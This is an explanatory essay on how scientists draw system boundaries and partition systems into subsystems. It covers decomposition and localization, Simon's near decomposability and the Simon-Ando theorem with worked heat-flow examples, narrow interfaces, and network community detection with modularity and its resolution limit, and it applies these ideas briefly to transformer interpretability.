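# The boundary problem: deciding what counts as a subsystem, and which interactions the decision leaves out

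## Systems, subsystems and the two boundary decisions

The boundary problem is how to decide which things belong to a system under study and how to divide that system into parts. It arises because the things scientists study seldom have usable boundaries. A forest exchanges water and air with everything around it, and a region of the brain may have direct connections to many others. Nobody can study all of these connections at once, so investigators treat some things as the system and the rest as its surroundings, and within the system they pick out groups that they can examine more or less separately. Every such boundary cuts across some interactions, which are then easy to neglect. Ecologists, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers of science have worked on where to draw these boundaries. More recently, the problem has arisen in research on artificial neural networks, where investigators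 can inspect every part of the system but still have to decide which parts belong together.

### Basic terms

*From modularity to emergence* (Chen and Crilly, 2016), a primer for engineers and scientists, defines a system as a set of entities and the relationships between them. One of its two running examples is a table lamp, which consists of a base, a bulb and a shade. The other is a rainforest, which consists of producers such as trees and ferns, consumers such as grasshoppers and iguanas, and non-living elements such as water and minerals. A subsystem is a subset of a system's entities and relationships, such as the bulb with its base. A system's environment is whatever lies outside it but inside some larger system that contains it. These terms are relative to the system being considered. The shade is part of the lamp, but it belongs to the environment of the bulb with its base.

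An interaction is any dependence of one part's behaviour on another part's state. Grasshoppers in the forest interact with both plants and predators, because the number of grasshoppers depends on how much food and how many predators there are. A module is a subsystem whose elements interact more with each other, or share a function more, than they do with the rest of the system. The light bulb is a module because what happens inside it affects the rest of the lamp only through a few properties, such as its fitting and wattage. Chen and Crilly's stricter standard requires that an investigator can treat the elements as a single unit, that the unit maps onto one particular function, and that its interactions with everything else are well defined. The lamp meets this standard more easily than the rainforest, where the interactions are less well defined and often depend on one another.

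A phenomenon is the behaviour that an investigator sets out to explain, such as the pumping of blood. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce that behaviour. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* uses the heart as an example. Its four chambers contract and relax, its four valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and it works only if these operations happen in the right places and in a precisely timed order. A mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, whereas one can list a system's parts without mentioning what the system does.

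### The outer boundary and the inner partition

"Drawing a boundary" can refer to two different decisions. The first sets the system boundary, which determines what is in the system. The second chooses a partition, which divides the system's elements into groups that the investigator treats as subsystems. Two ecologists may agree on where the rainforest ends but disagree about whether to group its animals by diet or by how high in the canopy they live, or they may agree on the groups but disagree about whether the rivers that flow into the forest belong to the system.

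Choosing a partition also means choosing how finely to divide. Chen and Crilly distinguish the scope of a description, the set of elements in it, from its resolution, the set of distinctions it draws between them. For example, "consumers" and "grasshoppers, iguanas and vampire bats" can cover the same animals at different resolutions.

The two boundary decisions involve different work. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, which deals with research on daily biological rhythms, treats taking a mechanism apart and situating it as separate tasks. People understandably confuse the two decisions because, once an investigator studies one subsystem of a partition alone, the line around it becomes the outer boundary of the new study, and its former neighbours become surroundings.

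Either decision can leave out something that matters or include something that does not. An outer boundary drawn around a yeast cell, for example, can leave out too much. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that yeast cells ferment only when glucose and ADP (a molecule involved in the cell's energy supply) are available and oxygen is not. A biologist who looks only inside the cell membrane, and who happens to keep every flask sealed, will see fermentation each time and may credit it to the cell's enzymes alone. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that researchers who vary the external conditions often find that these form an organised system of their own, a larger mechanism that contains the first.

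The opposite mistake is to include the paint on the lamp's base in an explanation of how the lamp gives light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists the norm that scientific explanations should include only relevant factors. The mistake is harmless for a lamp, but in a system with thousands of parts, each irrelevant part adds interactions to check and makes the relevant ones harder to find.

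Partitions fail in the same two ways. Suppose a physiologist includes the heart's pacemaker in the system but groups it with the nerves instead of with the chambers and valves. The "pump" group then lacks the part that sets its timing, so studying that group alone will not explain the rhythm. The visual system may be a group with too much in it. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* quotes Robert Cummins and colleagues, who suggest that the visual system is a collection of largely independent modules. On their view, most of these modules serve quick loops from perception to action and have no role in building a conscious three-dimensional picture of the world. If they are right, a neuroscientist would be mistaken to look for the way these modules combine into one visual process, because there is no such process.

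Omissions at the outer boundary are usually harder to notice than omissions between subsystems. An interaction between two subsystems still has both ends on the diagram, so researchers can go back and measure it. If an interaction crosses the outer boundary, one end becomes a background condition, which researchers tend not to vary.

### Decomposition and localization

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson drew on historical cases from the life sciences to give an influential account of how scientists find a system's parts when they do not yet understand the system. The book's opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, starts from the limits of human reasoning. People do not search through all the possible explanations, even when a problem is simple enough to allow it, so they need shortcuts. The shortcut that Bechtel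 and Richardson describe is particularly suited to ill-defined problems, in which neither the criteria for a correct solution nor the means of reaching one are clear.

Identifying subsystems takes two steps, decomposition and localization. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes decomposition as identifying the component tasks a system must perform to do what it does. Localization means finding the components that perform them. For example, in 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area in the frontal cortex. Bechtel and Richardson call this a direct localization, since it assigns a whole capacity to one component. Direct localizations explain little. Even if Broca was right about where the brain produces speech, he had not explained how that area does it. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas, which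 makes his account a complex localization. Researchers often later discover feedback between the components, and then they model what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems.

A failed localization is still useful. Ylikoski recommends starting with simple hypotheses because they can fail in only a few ways, which gives the researcher a good chance of working out why one failed. The list of tasks may be wrong or too coarse. The researcher may also have misidentified the boundaries of the system itself, in which case trouble with the inner partition has exposed a mistake in the outer boundary.

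The strategy assumes that investigators can study the parts mostly one at a time. The economist Herbert Simon called a system that allows this "nearly decomposable", meaning roughly that interactions within subsystems matter more than interactions between them. Biochemists, for example, often break a pathway into parts and analyse each in isolation, as the thesis *Decomposing complexity* describes. They assume that what they learn about the parts will explain how the whole pathway behaves over time.

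The assumption is weaker than it may sound. Ylikoski notes that a localized function can be spread over separate regions, and that one region can serve several functions. Bechtel asks only for "first-order independence", meaning that one can state what each component does even though other components modulate it. His example is Felleman and van Essen's 1991 model of macaque vision, which contains 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of those possible. Even so, researchers find that different regions process colour, shape and movement.

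Silberstein and Chemero dispute that this is enough. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, they argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. Ylikoski replies to doubts of this kind that most biological systems have turned out to be decomposable enough for researchers to make progress, and that nobody has a clear idea of how to study one that is not. The second point seems stronger than the first, because scientists who rely on a strategy will best understand the systems that suit it, so their record of success partly reflects where the strategy could work. Ylikoski himself describes the strategy as fallible and systematically biased. Where its assumption of decomposability is false, it will keep producing the same sort of wrong answer.

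### Parts found by structure and parts found by function

Localization is nontrivial because there are two ways to identify a part. Investigators find structural parts by looking at how a thing is built. For example, a cell has a membrane around it, the cortex has visible layers, and a lamp comes apart at the screw fitting. Investigators find functional parts by asking what work the system has to do. The "consumers" in a rainforest are a functional part. They live all over the forest with no membrane around them, and they are grouped by their role in the food supply.

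The two kinds of part need not correspond. One example is the speed governor that James Watt used on steam engines. It has a spindle mounted on the flywheel, with arms that swing outwards as the wheel turns faster, and a linkage that closes the steam valve as the arms rise. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared it with an imaginary computer program that would regulate the same engine in a series of distinct operations. Bechtel accepts that the program's operations do not correspond to the jobs of the spindle, the arms and the linkage, but he insists that the governor has parts with different jobs. An engineer who looked for the program's operations in Watt's device would not find them, and might wrongly conclude that the device has no parts worth naming.

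Investigators need to analyse both tasks and structure. Many different mechanisms could in principle produce the same behaviour, so analysing tasks alone cannot show which one does. But an anatomist with no account of the tasks would not know what to localize. To localize a task is to claim that a particular structural part performs it, and evidence can count against that claim.

### What a trained neural network consists of

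A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations, arranged in a stack of layers. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted step by step during training to improve the outputs, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, which change with every input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately using a row of units called neurons. Heads and MLPs both take their input from the residual stream and add their output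 back into it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write this as a sum. With normalisation steps left aside, the stream after layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 encodes the input tokens, a_k is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k is the output of that layer's MLP.

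Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution, or replacing it with a neutral or resampled value, and then letting the rest of the network run. For an attention head, they might substitute zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. Ablation is an intervention, meaning that researchers change one part to see what else changes. It resembles the study of brain damage, except that researchers can undo an ablation.

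### Why access to every weight does not settle the boundaries

A researcher with a copy of the weights has a complete and exact record of the system's structure, which no neuroscientist has. Heads and layers are structural parts with sharp boundaries, because the designers defined them. But the designers specified how the network would learn, and training determined what it learned, so a particular task isn't necessarily carried out within one head or one layer.

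A transformer's wiring is little help in grouping its components, because each component can take in what any component in an earlier layer has added to the residual stream. In a small transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each, there are 9,504 pairs in which the later head has access to the earlier one's output. Every possible connection from an earlier layer to a later one is present, compared with about a third of the possible connections among the macaque's visual regions. How much each connection matters for a given behaviour varies widely, and depends on the input as well as the weights.

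Using smaller units does not remove the difficulty. Barez and colleagues describe many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Such a neuron would have to belong to several functional groups at once. Even the individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that performs the same computation with different numbers in every position. A meaningful part of the stream may therefore be a direction that runs across all of the coordinates, and the list of weights does not identify that direction. Researchers who want to isolate a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a specified behaviour, have to choose their units first.

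Ablation supplies evidence about function that the weights alone do not, but that evidence can be misread. Neuropsychologists have long relied on double dissociations, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Many took this pattern as a sign that the brain handles the two abilities in separate pathways. In 1996 Plaut and colleagues produced double dissociations from single neural networks. Bechtel concludes that the pattern does not by itself demonstrate totally separate pathways. He also thinks the pattern arises in these networks because their regions do different work, so damage in different places causes different deficits. On that reading, the damage reveals a real division of labour inside the network but does not show where one subsystem stops and the next begins.

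## Placing boundaries where interactions are weak

One way to set the boundaries between subsystems is to measure how strongly the elements affect each other and draw the lines where the effects are weakest. The classic statement of this criterion is in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which starts with the example of gases. In a very thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat every molecule as independent. In a denser gas, the forces between molecules begin to matter, but they are still much weaker than the forces within molecules. Simon calls a system in that condition nearly decomposable.

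### The building with insulated rooms

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but not perfect insulators. Poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles, and each cubicle has a thermometer. At the start, the temperature varies widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

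Simon represents the building as a matrix of coefficients, each giving the rate at which heat flows from one cubicle to another per degree of temperature difference. His example has eight cubicles in three rooms. The coefficient is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, 1 or 2 for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. With the cubicles listed room by room, all the large coefficients fall within square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or small.

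Simon concludes from this structure that each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run its behaviour depends on the others only "in an aggregate way". Once the cubicles in each room of the building have settled to a common temperature, someone predicting what happens to one room needs the average temperatures of the other rooms but not the readings from their separate cubicles, so one thermometer per room is enough.

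The rooms in the building are visible, but when the groups aren't known beforehand, the investigator has to find an ordering of the rows and columns that reveals the blocks. This is the task of graph clustering. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010) bases a clustering method on the theory behind Simon's example.

### Four cubicles worked through

A smaller building shows where the two propositions come from. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each. Heat passes between A1 and A2, and between B1 and B2, with coupling *a*. It passes through the room wall between A1 and B1, and between A2 and B2, with coupling *e*. If each cubicle's name stands for its temperature, then

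dA1/dt = *a*(A2 − A1) + *e*(B1 − A1)

and the equations for the other three cubicles have the same form. Any set of starting temperatures is a sum of four patterns, and each pattern fades at its own constant rate. A pattern with decay rate *r* has shrunk to exp(−*rt*) of its original size by time *t*.

| Pattern | Decay rate | *a* = 100, *e* = 1 | *a* = 100, *e* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cubicles at the same temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
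| Room A warmer than room B | 2*e* | 2 | 200 |
| A1 and B1 warmer than A2 and B2 | 2*a* | 200 | 200 |
| A1 and B2 warmer than A2 and B1 | 2*a* + 2*e* | 202 | 400 |

When *e* is 1, the temperature differences within the rooms fade about a hundred times as fast as the difference between the rooms. Suppose A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, B1 at 14 and B2 at 16, so the room averages are 25 and 15. At *t* = 0.01, room A's cubicles are at about 25.6 and 24.2 degrees, and room B's are at about 15.0 and 15.2. At *t* = 0.5, both cubicles in room A are at 21.8 and both in room B are at 18.2.

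If we treat the rooms as isolated, we predict that their averages will stay at 25 and 15 degrees. At *t* = 0.01 this is nearly right, because the difference between the averages has shrunk by only 2%, from 10 degrees to 9.8. At *t* = 0.5 it has shrunk by 63%, to 3.7 degrees, and the prediction for room A is more than 3 degrees too high. Both rooms end up at 20 degrees however small *e* is, as long as it is not zero, so a weaker link through the wall delays the effect of one room on the other but does not reduce the eventual effect.

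When *e* equals *a*, the four cubicles form a ring with four equally strong links. The difference between the rooms then fades at the same rate as the difference between the pair A1 and B1 and the pair A2 and B2. Grouping the cubicles by room therefore works no better than grouping them across the rooms, and neither works well, since either difference shrinks by 86% by *t* = 0.01. If *e* is larger than *a*, the better grouping runs across the rooms. As *e* increases, the rooms gradually become worse subsystems, with no sharp cutoff. At *e* = 50, the four rates are 0, 100, 200 and 300, and the rooms are still the better grouping, but only by a factor of two.

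### What Simon and Ando proved

Simon's two propositions summarise a mathematical result from the year before his essay. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems and an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. The independent subsystems describe the short run and the aggregate system describes the long run. They took this to justify economists' practice of ignoring weak links when studying one part of an economy at a time.

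Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem for a Markov chain, which is a system that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. Let *x*(*t*) be the list of probabilities of being in each state at time *t*, and let *P* be the matrix of transition probabilities, so that *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)*P*. Divide the states into two groups, and let *P*\* be a similar matrix that allows no movement between the groups. Now choose any tolerance η greater than zero. Simon and Ando proved that there is some δ greater than zero, and some time *T*, such that two approximations hold whenever *P* differs from *P*\* by no more than δ:

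- Before *T*, one can let each group evolve alone, and the result stays within η of the true *x*(*t*).
- At all times, and most usefully after *T*, a system with one variable per group predicts the total probability in each group to within η. After *T*, one can also recover the probabilities of the individual states from these totals, because the proportions within each group have settled.

Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes how the rows within each diagonal block of the matrix become nearly identical after a fairly short run of steps. By then, it no longer matters where in the group the system started.

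The result strictly applies only to linear relations, in which each effect is proportional to its cause, as Fisher and Ando (1962) note in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar long-run results for one type of non-linear economic model, but they do not cover non-linear systems in general.

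The theorem also guarantees that some level of coupling is weak enough, but it gives no single figure for that level. Yu and colleagues point out that the threshold δ can depend on every entry in the diagonal blocks, so applying the theorem requires full knowledge of the system. The threshold applies to the combined strength of the links between groups, since many weak links can add up. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, made the size of the error more definite by relating it to the strongest coupling between groups and to two properties of the groups themselves. These are, roughly, how sensitive a group's behaviour is to small changes and how far the group is from separating into smaller ones.

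Each group has to settle internally much faster than anything leaks out of it. Comparing individual links is not enough to check this, because a chain of strong links can still be slow. If each room in the example had twenty cubicles in a row instead of two, with a coupling of 100 between neighbours in the row and 1 through the wall between each facing pair, the difference between the rooms would still fade at a rate of 2. But a temperature difference between the two ends of a room would fade at a rate of only about 2.5, because the heat would have to pass through all the cubicles in between. The rooms would take almost as long to settle internally as to even out with each other, even though every link inside them is a hundred times as strong as every link between them.

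Finally, the theorem requires a partition that puts every element into exactly one group, and every group must settle internally before any group appreciably affects another. Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect large, varied networks to be so uniform. An investigator can impose the uniformity by merging, splitting or trimming groups, but may then divide structures that do behave as units.

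### The time scale and the tolerated error

Weak coupling justifies treating subsystems as isolated and replacing each one by its average, but these two simplifications hold over different periods. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues describe the order in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. At first, the subsystems are effectively isolated but have not settled, so one cannot yet use averages. Later, the averages suffice, but the subsystems are no longer isolated. If the coupling is weak enough, both simplifications hold for a period in between.

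Whether that period exists depends on how much error the investigator tolerates. Take the four cubicles with *a* = 100 and *e* = 1, and a tolerance of 5%. The differences inside the rooms fall to 5% of their original size by about *t* = 0.015, and the difference between the rooms does not shrink by 5% until about *t* = 0.026. Between those times, each room is both settled and effectively isolated. With a tolerance of 1%, there is no such period, because the rooms take until 0.023 to settle but count as isolated only until 0.005. Reducing *e* to 0.1 restores the period, because the rooms then count as isolated until 0.05. This fits Fisher and Ando's remark that "sufficiently weak" has no meaning until someone sets a standard of approximation. For any standard short of perfection, some nonzero coupling is weak enough to meet it.

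The best unit of study also depends on the period of interest. At *t* = 0.0001, even the differences inside the rooms have shrunk by only 2%, so an investigator could treat each cubicle as a separate system. By *t* = 2, the difference between the rooms has almost disappeared, so one thermometer is enough for the whole building.

Yu and colleagues built a measure that makes this dependence explicit. They imagine a walker moving at random along the links of a network, and score a group of nodes at time *t* by the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, retention and mixing. Retention is the probability that a walker who starts inside the group has not left by time *t*. Mixing is higher when the walker's position at time *t* depends less on where in the group it started. They applied the measure to an artificial network of 256 nodes, with groups of 16 nested inside groups of 64. As *t* increased,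 the best-scoring unit around a given node grew from the node itself to its group of 16, then to its group of 64, and then to the whole network.

On a uniform grid, the best-scoring group keeps growing slowly, whereas in less uniform networks it stays the same over a range of time scales and then jumps in size. Investigators can look for a boundary that remains the best over a wide range of time scales, because it is less likely to be a by-product of the time scale they happened to choose.

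The same researchers tested the effect of a badly placed boundary on a standard model of an electricity network, which consists of three identical smaller networks joined by a few extra links. When they replaced one of the three with a single variable, the simulated behaviour of the rest stayed close to the original, but it changed greatly when they replaced a group from an arbitrary division of the network into two. The groups' scores differed less than these results might suggest. The three smaller networks scored 0.75 to 0.81 and the two arbitrary groups scored 0.61 and 0.65, so replacing a group with a middling score may still cause a serious error.

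The choice of outer boundary also depends on time scale. Simon treated the outside walls of his building as perfect insulators, but real walls let some heat through. Suppose that each cubicle in the four-cubicle example loses heat to the outdoors with a coupling of 2. The building's average temperature then approaches the outdoor temperature at a rate of 2, the same rate at which heat flow through the inner wall evens out the temperatures of the two rooms. An investigator can therefore ignore heat exchange with the outdoors when studying how temperatures even out within each room, but not when studying how they even out between the rooms.

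### How common nearly decomposable systems are

Simon concedes that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable. But he claims that such systems are far from rare in nature, and that systems in which almost everything depends about equally on everything else are much less typical. For example, chemical bonds within molecules are stronger than the forces between molecules, and employees usually deal more with their own department than with others. Prices depend mainly on the prices and quantities of a few related goods, together with some general economic conditions, though Simon allows an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

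Simon explains why such systems are common with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to finish a watch in one go, because a half-built watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small piece he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus will need about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. (A full calculation of the expected time gives closer to two thousand, which doesn't change the argument.) Simon infers that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so most of the complex things we find will consist of subsystems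 made of smaller subsystems.

The parable supports a hierarchy of parts better than weak interactions between them. Hora's subassemblies have to hold together on his workbench, but the argument doesn't require them to interact weakly in the finished watch, where gears drive one another. Components that arose separately could likewise become closely dependent on each other after they combined.

Simon also suggests that we may largely fail to observe or understand important complex systems that are not hierarchic, if any exist, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. He does not settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it only looks hierarchic because we fail to notice the rest. He thinks the evolutionary argument makes the first explanation at least half the truth.

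The essay *Complex systems* expresses doubt that Simon's reasons apply to societies. Crime, school truancy and property values in a city result from many processes, only some of them designed, that often affect each other strongly. Simon's social examples are mostly formal organisations, which people deliberately divide into departments, so they are a poor guide to how a city works.

Shpak and colleagues studied near decomposability in mathematical models of evolution, where the elements are genotypes and the links are the ways one genotype gives rise to another. When offspring differ from their parents only by single mutations, and mutations are rare enough, a wide range of models meet Simon and Ando's condition, some only trivially. The condition appears hard to meet under recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents and can therefore connect genotypes many mutations apart. Whether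 the same genotypes fall into nearly independent groups depends on the process that links them, so a list of a system's elements is not enough to determine whether the system is nearly decomposable.

### Boundaries at narrow interfaces

Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, names the philosopher John Haugeland among those who applied Simon's idea to the boundaries of mechanisms. Haugeland's 1998 version focuses more on how simple interactions are than on how strong they are. He places boundaries at interfaces, which are points of contact, such as the fitting of a light bulb, where the interactions between two components are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. A component is a part that interacts with other components only through such interfaces. Haugeland used the idea to argue that mind, body and world exchange too much, through too many channels at once, to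 count as separate components.

Weak interactions and narrow interfaces often coincide. Once the rooms in Simon's building have settled, each affects its neighbours only through its average temperature, which is about as narrow as an interface can be. But a narrow interface can also carry a strong interaction. If a switch in room A controls a powerful heater in room B, the signal has only two values, on and off, yet it may change the temperature of room B far more than the heat that comes through the wall. Judged by the strength of the interaction, the rooms belong together, but judged by the narrowness of the interface they remain separate, because an investigator can study room B knowing nothing about room A except the position of the switch. Simon observed that nerve cells and telephone wires also allow strong and very specific interactions over great distances. For systems that work by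 sending signals, Haugeland's criterion of narrowness seems more useful.

Whether an interface is narrow is still largely a matter of judgement, because it depends on which interactions count as relevant. A bulb also warms the lampshade, for example, and describing the pattern of warmth across the shade may take many numbers. We can ignore that warmth when explaining how the lamp gives light, but not when explaining why the shade has turned brown.

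### Objections to interaction strength as a criterion

Kaiser argues that interaction strength is a poor way to decide what belongs to a mechanism, partly because strengths are difficult to assess and compare. All the links in Simon's building carry heat, so they can be measured in the same unit, but a chemical signal and a mechanical pull have no obvious common unit. Even for a single kind of link, the number depends on the units chosen. If an ecologist counts iguanas in hundreds instead of singly, the coefficient for their effect on grasshoppers becomes a hundred times as large, although the effect itself is the same.

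Comparing how quickly disturbances fade avoids part of this difficulty, because decay rates, unlike coefficients, do not depend on the units the ecologist chooses for the animals. But finding the rates requires a model of the whole system or long observation of it, and in a non-linear system the rates can change with the system's state. Researchers who study different kinds of interaction may also draw different boundaries, which is close to what the philosopher William Wimsatt means by interactional complexity.

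Kaiser also objects that one needs a threshold for "strong", which will depend on researchers' practical considerations. Simon would probably not have denied this, since he writes that in most natural systems it is "somewhat arbitrary" where we stop partitioning and which subsystems we take as elementary. One biologist may treat a cell as elementary, another a protein molecule, and a third a single amino acid residue.

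How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how the interaction strengths are distributed. Simon gives the energy of a typical covalent bond as 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of a hydrogen bond as about 10. In a glass of water, any threshold between the two picks out the same molecules, so chemists with different tolerances will draw the same boundaries. Where strengths vary without a gap, a small change in the threshold can move the boundary. The method also fails for a table-salt crystal, because ionic bonds hold the whole crystal together and no threshold will divide it into separate molecules. The objection is therefore serious mainly where there is no wide gap. In either case, researchers can state their tolerance and time scale so that others can check whether the boundary follows from them.

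Kaiser's most serious objection, which she takes from the philosopher Carl Craver, is that a criterion based on strength does not exclude background conditions or sterile effects, meaning effects that contribute nothing to the behaviour under study. The thermometers in Simon's building illustrate the problem with sterile effects. Each one exchanges heat readily with the air in its cubicle, so the criterion would put it in the room's subsystem, even though the thermometers play almost no part in how the building reaches an even temperature. The heart's oxygen supply is an example of a background condition. The heart's muscle depends heavily on it, but a physiologist explaining why the chambers contract in a particular order may treat it as given.

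Better measurements would not remove this problem, because which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the investigator's question, and the matrix of heat-flow coefficients is the same for every question. Kaiser accepts that interaction strength may help to identify biological objects such as populations and ecosystems. An ecologist who wants to know which animals form one population can reasonably look for those that breed mostly with each other. But a physiologist who wants to know which parts make a muscle contract needs evidence about contraction, which the strength of the links between the parts does not provide.

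## Finding modules by partitioning a network graph

To apply Simon's criterion, someone has to find the blocks in a matrix of interactions. Network researchers have automated that search. They represent the system as a graph, give each partition into groups a score, and have a computer search for the highest-scoring one. They call the task community detection and the groups communities or modules.

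### From a system to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with links between pairs of them. Each link can have a weight that represents the strength of an interaction. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) represented the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* as a graph with 306 nodes for the neurons and 2,345 links for the synapses and other junctions between them. In their graph of yeast, each node was a group of genes that the cell transcribes together, and each link meant that one group activates another.

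The list of nodes fixes the system boundary before any algorithm runs, and the choice between single genes and groups of genes fixes the resolution. The choice of links determines which interactions the algorithm can take into account. A graph of the worm's synapses, for example, leaves out hormones that reach many neurons at once. Fortunato and Barthélemy treated every link as two-way, although most of the networks they analysed had directed links. An ordinary graph also cannot represent an effect that appears only when three components act together, because each link joins exactly two nodes. Two biologists who study the same worm may therefore start from different graphs and get different modules, even if the algorithm works perfectly.

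### Modularity

The best-known score for a partition is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. A good partition should have many links inside its groups. Counting those links is not enough, though, because a single group that contains the whole network has all of them. Q therefore subtracts the number of inside links that one would expect by chance:

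Q = Σ_s [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, l_s is the number inside group s, and d_s is the group's total degree, found by adding up the number of links at each of its nodes. The second term comes from comparing the network with a random graph in which every node keeps its number of links. Such a graph can be made by cutting every link in half and rejoining the 2L loose ends at random. A fraction d_s/2L of the ends belong to group s, so the chance that both ends of a link belong to it is about (d_s/2L)².

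For example, two triangles joined by one link have seven links in total, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has a total degree of 7. If each triangle is its own group, Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all six nodes are in one group, Q is zero.

Nobody can check every partition of a large network, since even ten nodes have 115,975 of them. Newman and Girvan's algorithm finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes and counts how many run along each link. Links that bridge two groups carry many of these paths. The algorithm removes the link with the highest count, recounts, and repeats, splitting the network into more and more pieces. The analyst calculates Q at each stage and keeps the partition with the highest value. Other algorithms search for high values of Q directly. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a partition, including some that lower Q,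 so that it does not settle too early on a partition that small changes can't improve. It is accurate but slow. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) describes a faster method based on the eigenvectors of a matrix.

Newman and Girvan tested their approach on friendships in a karate club with 34 members, which had split in two after a dispute over fees. Using the friendships from before the split, their algorithm divided the club into two groups with a Q of around 0.4 and placed only one member on the wrong side. A variant that counts random walks instead of shortest paths placed everyone correctly. But that variant also gave a division into four groups a higher Q than the actual split, so an analyst who didn't know the club's history would have reported four groups.

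### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy found a more systematic problem. They considered a ring of 30 cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other. Each clique has five nodes and ten links, and a single link joins it to the next clique, so the network has 330 links in all. It's hard to think of clearer modules than these cliques, but Q is higher when we merge neighbouring cliques in pairs than when we treat each clique as its own module.

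| | 30 single cliques | 15 merged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside each group | 10 | 21 |
| Total degree of each group | 22 | 44 |
| Fraction of all links inside groups | 300/330 = 0.909 | 315/330 = 0.955 |
| Fraction expected by chance | 30 × (22/660)² = 0.033 | 15 × (44/660)² = 0.067 |
| Q | 0.876 | 0.888 |

In the random graph, the expected number of links between two particular cliques is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Neighbouring cliques have one link between them, which is more than expected, so it counts as evidence that they belong together. As the network grows, the expected number falls and a single link counts as stronger evidence. With five-node cliques, merging pairs raises Q once the ring has more than 22 cliques. With more than 66, groups of three score higher than pairs.

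The outer boundary therefore affects the inner partition. In a ring of 20 cliques, the partition into single cliques has the higher Q. If the investigator extends the system by ten cliques on the far side of the ring, the best partition merges cliques whose own links have not changed.

Maximising Q merges any two linked modules that have fewer than about √(L/2) internal links each, however dense they are. In the ring of 30, the threshold is 12.8 links and each clique has ten. Modules with many links to the rest of the network can be merged at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of all the links. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace the problem to the assumption that a link from one node could go to any other node in the network. If we spread each clique's outside links thinly over all the other cliques instead of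 its two neighbours, the network comes close to meeting this assumption and the limit vanishes, but few real networks have links spread this way.

Fortunato and Barthélemy checked five real networks by maximising Q again inside each module they had found. The worm network's four modules split into 15, and the yeast network's nine split into 57. Each smaller group had more internal links than chance would predict, so it met the definition of a module implied by Q, even though the finer partition had a lower Q overall.

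Analysts can multiply the chance term by a number called the resolution parameter. A higher value gives smaller groups, but this helps only if analysts know what size to look for. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) reports that, in a test on a ring of 50 five-node cliques, the standard algorithm recovered the cliques only when the parameter was between 5 and 40. The paper's own method succeeded at the default value of 1, after the researchers set it to look for groups of two to eight nodes.

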